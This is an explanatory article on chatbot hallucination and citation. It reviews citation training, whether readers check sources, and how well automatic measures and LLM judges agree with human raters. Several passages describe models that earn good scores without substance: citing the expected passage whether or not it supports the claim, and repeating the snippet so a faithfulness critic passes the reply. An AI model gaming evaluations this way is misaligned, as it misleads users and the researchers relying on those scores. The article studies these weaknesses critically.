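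These results date from the GPT-4 generation. The judge is wrong on roughly one pair in eight, so small differences between models are unreliable.

People make citation errors too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who say about one in four references in medical journals contains errors. Many of these may be harmless slips in a name or page number, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%, but zero errors is probably not the right standard for an assistant.

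### Training a model to cite

A developer can train a model on replies that cite their sources, rather than just telling it to cite them. Pandya did this with six models of 250 million to 7 billion parameters, and claims in the paper's subtitle that the method reduces hallucination to zero in English and Hindi.

The training set combined Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial and DSTC9, a collection of customer-service conversations. Each reply cited a numbered passage. A translation program produced the Hindi versions. Training began with translation, then moved to writing cited replies in English, and then in both languages. A last stage rewarded correct citations and penalized wrong ones, but made almost no difference.

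The "zero" comes from an automatic measure that uses a classifier to judge whether one text follows from another. Nobody read the replies to check that result. The table shows the English scores of the smallest model, Flan-T5-Base, before any of this training and after the stage that taught it to cite.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Factual consistency, from 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
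| Citation F1, from 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Word overlap with the human reply (BLEU), from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Before training, the model's replies had almost nothing in common with the human ones, but its hallucination rate was already only 0.5%, which left little for training to reduce. The factual consistency score, which also comes from a classifier, stayed near the bottom of its scale. A score that low is hard to reconcile with replies that contain no unsupported claims.

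Citation F1 was also nearly perfect before training. Pandya comments that a larger model with a similar score produced the form of a citation without the substance. A model can therefore probably score well by writing the expected passage number, whether or not the passage supports the sentence.

LLaMA-3.2-1B had an English hallucination rate of 0.0% without citing anything. Pandya attributes this to the model avoiding specific claims. However, in one published sample, a user asks for confirmation of a restaurant booking, and the model gives the reference as 1ZQDOZ1A instead of ENOALFAV, an invented fact that the measure should catch.

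The evidence therefore doesn't justify the claim of zero hallucination. Human readers found hallucinations in about a fifth of the replies from T5, a closely related model, after it had trained on FaithDial. Pandya acknowledges that human evaluation might produce different results.

Another of Pandya's experiments is more informative because it tests whether a citation depends on its source. Pandya removed the cited passage from the input and counted how many of the citations disappeared. For Flan-T5-Base, the share that disappeared rose from 65% before training to 89% after, so its citations depended more on the passages. For Mistral-7B, the share fell from 77% to zero. The trained model kept citing the removed passages, presumably because it had learned to include a citation in replies of this kind.

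Gemma-2-2B also scored zero, which Pandya interprets in the same way, but this zero is uninformative. According to a note in the paper, Gemma had stopped producing citations on the 100 examples used for this test, so there was nothing to remove.

### Do readers check?

The best argument for citations is that they help readers find errors. A Swiss journalist could show that ChatGPT's export figures were missing from its sources only because ChatGPT had named those sources. If an answer gave the same invented figures without links, the reader would have to research them from scratch. Citations also let one careful reader or auditor expose errors for many others.

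Most people don't seem to use citations to check what AI assistants say. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Checking is probably rarer than that, since people may overstate good habits and may open links for other reasons, such as to read more.

Readers may judge an answer by the names of its sources instead. Another survey, reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), found that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. This shortcut is reasonable if the brand published the claim, but it fails badly when an assistant credits NPR with something NPR never reported.

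Even professionals who look at an AI assistant's sources may stop once they recognize a reputable journal, which doesn't establish that the article supports the advice. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with American and Dutch doctors, one doctor described using Perplexity because it lists its sources, which showed where the answer came from. Checking references gave doctors a sense of security.

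*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions a reader would need to ask: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. A visible link helps mainly with the first. Answering the other two takes time and often expertise, and the user already has a convenient answer.

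Experts sometimes fail to check references, even when checking is easy. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate of fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, most sharply as AI writing tools spread. Authors and peer reviewers had missed all of them, although a database search would have exposed each one. Only about one in 900 of the papers screened was affected, so the audit doesn't show that experts usually fail to check.

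Assistants could make citations much easier to check by showing the exact sentence that supports each claim. In the EBU and BBC study, Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, complained that some citations led to a website's front page or a list of articles, which made it almost impossible to find the relevant statement. Other links led to paywalled articles. With the supporting sentence shown, a reader could compare it with the claim in seconds, but would still need to open the page to see whether the sentence was satire or out of date.

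## Do the measures of hallucination see the errors?

A reader needs a minute or so to compare one claim with its source, which is too slow for a study of thousands of replies, so researchers often use a program instead. Many published hallucination rates are therefore only as reliable as the program that did the checking. Tests against human judgement show that these programs miss many errors and flag many replies that contain none.

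### One reply, three measures

Suppose the knowledge snippet describes *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* as a 1964 children's novel by Roald Dahl, and a chatbot replies, "I love that book! Roald Dahl wrote it in 1971." The reply names the right author but gives the wrong date, and its first sentence is an opinion.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) describes a question-based measure of the same name. Like FeQA, it generates questions whose answers are the names and noun phrases in a reply, then has a model answer them from the snippet. But Q² uses another model to compare the two answers, so it can match "LA" with "Los Angeles", which FeQA's word overlap would miss. Each question scores 1 if the answers agree, and 0 if they conflict or the snippet has no answer. In unclear cases, the score is the word overlap between the answers.

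Q² might generate the question "Who wrote it in 1971?" from the Dahl reply. Both the reply and the snippet give Roald Dahl, which scores 1. For "When did Roald Dahl write it?", the reply gives 1971 and the snippet 1964, which scores 0. Q² discards questions such as "What do I love?" to avoid judging opinions, so the reply's score is the average of the other two, 0.5. Honovich and colleagues flag any reply that scores 0.5 or less. But if the reply had also correctly called the book a children's novel, it would have scored 2/3 and would not have been flagged, despite the wrong date.

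An entailment classifier gives a single label for whether the whole reply follows from the snippet. It doesn't identify which words are unsupported.

A language model acting as a judge receives the same texts with written instructions. In one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues used for FACTS Grounding, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing a source (opinions and greetings, for example), and gives a reason. The whole reply fails if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

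The table shows what each measure should do with this reply, and with a version that has the right date.

| Measure | "I love that book! Roald Dahl wrote it in 1971." | The same reply with 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | Flags it, with a score of 0.5 | Passes it, with a score of 1 |
| Strict entailment classifier | Flags it | Flags it, because the snippet doesn't support "I love that book" |
| Language model as judge | Flags it | Passes it |

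### Right about systems, wrong about replies

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, half of them consistent with the snippet. Q² caught 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also flagged 32.1% of the consistent ones, for an accuracy of 77.3%. An entailment classifier applied to the whole reply reached 65.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

Opinions caused some of the false alarms despite the filter. One chatbot wrote that purple is its favourite colour and lies between red and blue. The second claim matches the snippet, but Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and found a different answer in the snippet. Pronouns also cause problems, because a question about what "he" won can't be answered without knowing who he is. For about 20% of randomly chosen replies, Q² produced no usable question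 and fell back on an entailment classifier.

Q² was much better at ranking whole systems. The team simulated chatbots with 5–25% inconsistent replies, and Q²'s ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Q²'s errors on single replies matter less in an average if they are about equally common for every system. The simulated chatbots met this condition because they drew on the same pool of replies. Real chatbots have different styles, and the measures favour some styles over others.

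### A preference for copying

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a dataset for testing measures of hallucination. It contains about 12,000 replies by four models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. Three people labelled each reply as fully supported by the snippet the model was given, not fully supported, or generic, and about 70% were not fully supported.

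The best entailment classifier had an F1 of only 46 out of 100 across the three labels. Most of the classifiers had trained on general collections of sentence pairs, from which a model mainly learns to spot contradictions. But chatbots more often add material that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

The measures also relied heavily on shared wording. On average, unsupported replies that copied long phrases from the snippet scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased it. For example, "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* is a 1964 children's novel by H. G. Wells" could outscore "Dahl's story about Charlie came out in the sixties". Knowledge F1 has the same weakness because it measures word overlap with the snippet.

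The classifiers did worse with longer sources. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, which have much longer snippets than Wizard of Wikipedia, they scored supported replies almost the same as unsupported ones. These classifiers are much smaller than current models, but researchers used similar measures to evaluate many of the grounded chatbots of the early 2020s.

### 1.4% or 19.9%

Dziri and colleagues trained the FaithDial critic, an entailment classifier, on 14,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia conversations that workers had marked as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful ones, most of which the workers had edited. On BEGIN, the critic was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a classifier trained on general sentence pairs.

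The next table compares the critic with human raters on versions of T5. Q² scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Training data and method | Flagged by the critic | Hallucinated, according to people | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, standard | 46.5% | 55.8% | 75.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL | 45.2% | 44.2% | 76.2 |
| FaithDial, standard | 4.3% | 23.2% | 79.5 |
| FaithDial, CTRL | 5.7% | 20.8% | 81.5 |
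| FaithDial, contrastive loss | 1.4% | 19.9% | 80.9 |

The critic came fairly close to the human raters for the models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, but people found 4 to 14 times as many hallucinations as the critic for those trained on FaithDial. People rated only 200 replies per model, but chance can't explain a difference between 1.4% and 19.9%, and the raters agreed closely with each other.

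The likely cause is that the critic and the chatbots learned from the same edited replies. All the critic's examples of hallucination were original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, often with personal remarks, and most of its examples of faithful replies were in the editors' style. It could do well partly by recognizing that style, which a chatbot trained on FaithDial also uses when it gets a fact wrong. Even on test examples from its own dataset, the critic was wrong 13.5% of the time, so it can't establish that a chatbot hallucinates in only 1.4% of its replies.

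Q² has the opposite problem. It rose by only 4 points when FaithDial replaced the original training data, although the human-rated hallucination rate fell by more than half. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² may fail to detect replies that are only partly hallucinated, such as the Dahl example with an extra correct phrase.

The critic overestimates hallucination in some cases and underestimates it in others, so researchers can't simply correct for its error. For a model trained and tested on Topical-Chat, it flagged 95.0% of replies, while people found hallucinations in 71.4%. For the FaithDial model on CMU-DoG, it flagged 21.8%, while people found hallucinations in 48.4%. All the measures, like the human ratings, showed that training on FaithDial reduced hallucination, but their estimates of how much remained varied widely.

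### What a snippet-only measure cannot detect

CHARP, the test in which the right answer depends on something the user said earlier, exposed a different fault in the critic. Ghaddar and colleagues ran the critic on CHARP's hard version, where people had also judged whether the chatbots' replies were correct.

| Replies | Flagged by the critic | Correct, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Written by annotators as the right answer | 16.0% | Correct by design |
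| GODEL | 0.6% | 13% |
| FLAN-T5 | 1.9% | 10% |

The critic flagged the correct human replies about 27 times as often as those from GODEL, which mostly failed the task. The reason is that its verdict depends on only two things:

verdict = f(snippet, reply)

The measure takes only the snippet and the reply as input, so it must give them the same verdict in every conversation, even if the reply answers one user's question and ignores another's. A chatbot that repeats the whole snippet will therefore always look faithful.

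Good replies can also look unfaithful. In the CHARP example about the baker in France, the right reply is that she could try Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine. The snippet supports the statement about bread but doesn't mention a sister or a move. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, the critic may be right to flag some of these replies, but a low score isn't a sign that the chatbot is doing its job. Q² and measures of similarity to the snippet have the same limitation.

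Giving a fact-checker the conversation helps if the checker uses that context well. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) found that replacing pronouns with what they referred to improved a fact-checker's results, as long as a filter rejected unreliable rewrites. Having a language model rewrite the whole claim at once lowered F1 from 61.1 to 56.9.

A stronger model can judge relevance as well as support. Ghaddar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort replies into the same categories people used, such as answering the user or repeating an irrelevant fact. GPT-4 Turbo agreed closely with people on replies from the Llama-2 model trained on FaithDial (kappa 0.88–0.89), although it sometimes mistook a wrong combination of two facts for a severe hallucination.

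### Better scores with worse use of the conversation

Developers can also train a checker on conversations, which usually raises its score on similar conversations. In *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (2023), this training lowered accuracy by up to 15% on FEVER, a test of ordinary written claims.

Training a checker can also introduce new errors on conversations themselves. In *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) trained six checkers and tested each on three sets of dialogue claims. The F1 score rose in all 18 comparisons, by 1.3 to 60.3 points. But in each comparison, 3.1–12.5% of the cases examined were ones the checker judged correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

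In one case, "it" referred to a diet the speakers had been discussing. The evidence repeatedly mentioned the "Paleolithic diet", which seemed to fit the reply. The checker correctly marked the claim as refuted before training, but marked it as supported afterwards.

To see whether such errors had a common cause, Park and Zubiaga hid words in the evidence and measured how much the checker's preference for the correct label fell. They did the same with the conversation and subtracted:

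sensitivity = fall from hiding evidence − fall from hiding conversation

Both falls include a correction for the effect of hiding comparable words. A higher value means the checker depends more on the evidence relative to the conversation. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the value was higher for newly wrong cases than for cases that stayed correct. It was higher in all 18 when the team repeated the training with a different random starting point.

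The consistent direction of the results suggests that the checkers had become too dependent on matching words in the evidence. However, the uncertainty range excluded zero in only 7 of the 18 comparisons, and the test covered a narrow set of cases involving pronouns. Park and Zubiaga say the pattern is descriptive and does not prove a cause. When they tried to use it to repair errors, they corrected 17 of 163 newly wrong cases but made at least 51 of 704 correct ones wrong.

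A combined score can hide other weaknesses. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) examined four trained checkers that never correctly recognized a claim with too little evidence. Their combined score for answers and evidence still rose by 9.61 points. Most of that gain remained when the answers were held fixed, so it came from better evidence.

### How good are the judges?

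FACTS Grounding uses language models as judges because its documents can run to tens of thousands of words, too long for most small classifiers. For the first version, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge and kept the one whose verdicts best matched people's on about 400 replies. With these prompts, GPT-4o still passed 32% of the replies that people had found unsupported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%.

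Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem, because most of the replies were supported. With one of the rejected prompts, GPT-4o agreed with people on 84% of replies but marked 98% of the unsupported ones as supported.

The choice of judge also changes the result. On the same public prompts, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge but 50% with GPT-4o. Models rated their own replies about 3% higher on average, which is why the benchmark uses several judges.

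The second version, by Cheng and colleagues, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table gives their error rates on 320 human-labelled replies, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Supported replies it failed | Unsupported replies it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% (42 of 252) | 51% (35 of 68) |
| GPT-5 | 27% (69 of 252) | 32% (22 of 68) |

If these rates held for every model, the expected score of a model whose true share of supported replies is t would be about

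score ≈ 0.78t + 0.42(1 − t)

Under this formula, a flawless model would score 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading score of 74.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 89%. But o4-mini scored 29.3%, below the formula's minimum of 42%. The benchmark also marks unhelpful replies as failures, which may explain part of that gap. The judges' error rates probably also vary from model to model, so the formula can't recover the true scores.

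Judges do much better on single claims. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on 12 sets of claims paired with documents. GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 86.1, and GPT-4o had 76.1. Their own checker, FaithLens, has only 8 billion parameters but reached 86.4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's cost. Training rewarded it for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict.

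The judges for FACTS Grounding had an F1 of only about 65, but they had to give one verdict on each long reply. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would fail about a third of flawless replies with 20 claims each (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), if its mistakes were independent. Si and colleagues also used a cleaned version of their test sets, because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors in the test set.

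### Two definitions, three replies

Even perfect measures would give different rates if they defined hallucination differently. Shuster and colleagues mainly defined it as a false statement when they had people rate chatbots that searched Wikipedia. The BEGIN annotators counted anything the snippet didn't fully support, including true facts and personal opinions. The table applies both definitions to three replies about Roald Dahl's 1964 novel.

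| Reply | Counts as false? | Counts as unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| "Roald Dahl also wrote *The BFG*." | No | Yes |
| "I loved that book as a child." | No | Yes |
| "Roald Dahl wrote it in 1971." | Yes | Yes |

The same chatbot would have a hallucination rate of 33% in one study and 100% in the other. The definition based on support can also be the more lenient one, because a false reply passes if it repeats an error in the snippet. The second reply would pass under the FACTS Grounding rules because it needs no source.

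The rates of 7.9% for Shuster and colleagues' best system and 19.9% for the best FaithDial model therefore don't show that the first was more faithful, because the raters used different definitions and read replies to different conversations. Rates can differ even between studies with similar definitions. People found unsupported material in 30.8% of CTRL's replies in BEGIN, 36.0% in the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia and 44.2% in the FaithDial study. These studies used different base models or test conversations.

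The error rate also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, 64% of its replies with 20 claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

Current models also rank differently under the two definitions. Cheng and colleagues tested the same models on FACTS Grounding and on short factual questions without a source. The table gives the results from December 2025. Failures on FACTS Grounding include unhelpful replies. On the short questions, a reply counts as wrong if the model neither answered correctly nor declined to answer.

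| Model | Failed FACTS Grounding | Wrong answers without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.9% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 46% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro stay within a supplied document almost equally well, but Flash gave nearly three times as many wrong answers from memory. These figures give a developer little reason to prefer either model for summarizing supplied reports, but Gemini 3 Pro would be much safer for a chatbot that must sometimes answer without a source.
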